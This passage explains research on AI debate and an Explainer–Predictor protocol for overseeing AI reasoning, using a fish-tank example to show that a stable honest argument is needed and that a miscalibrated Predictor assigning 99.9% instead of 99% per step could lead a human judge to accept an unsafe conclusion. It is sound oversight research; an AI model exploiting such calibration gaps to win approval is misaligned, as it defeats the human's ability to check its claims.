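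Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion. A correct argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be nearly certain may not be stable. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99%, and the prover may be unable to show that any step deserves more. The protocol therefore blocks some false conclusions but leaves some true ones unproved. Failing to prove a true conclusion is safer than accepting a false one when deciding whether to add fish to a tank, but such failures could make the method useless for many decisions. People also have to judge the smallest claims correctly.

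Fornasiere and colleagues cite this work as related to their own design. Suppose the Explainer gives the owner a 100-step argument that a saltwater tank is safe, and the Predictor gives each step a probability of 99%. Even if she reads it all and finds nothing wrong, she can turn it down, because it guarantees only a 37% chance that the tank is safe and she needs at least 80%. This protects her only if the Predictor's probabilities are right. If it wrongly gave each step 99.9%, the guarantee would rise to 90%, and to catch the error she would have to tell 99% from 99.9% in steps that all look correct to her.
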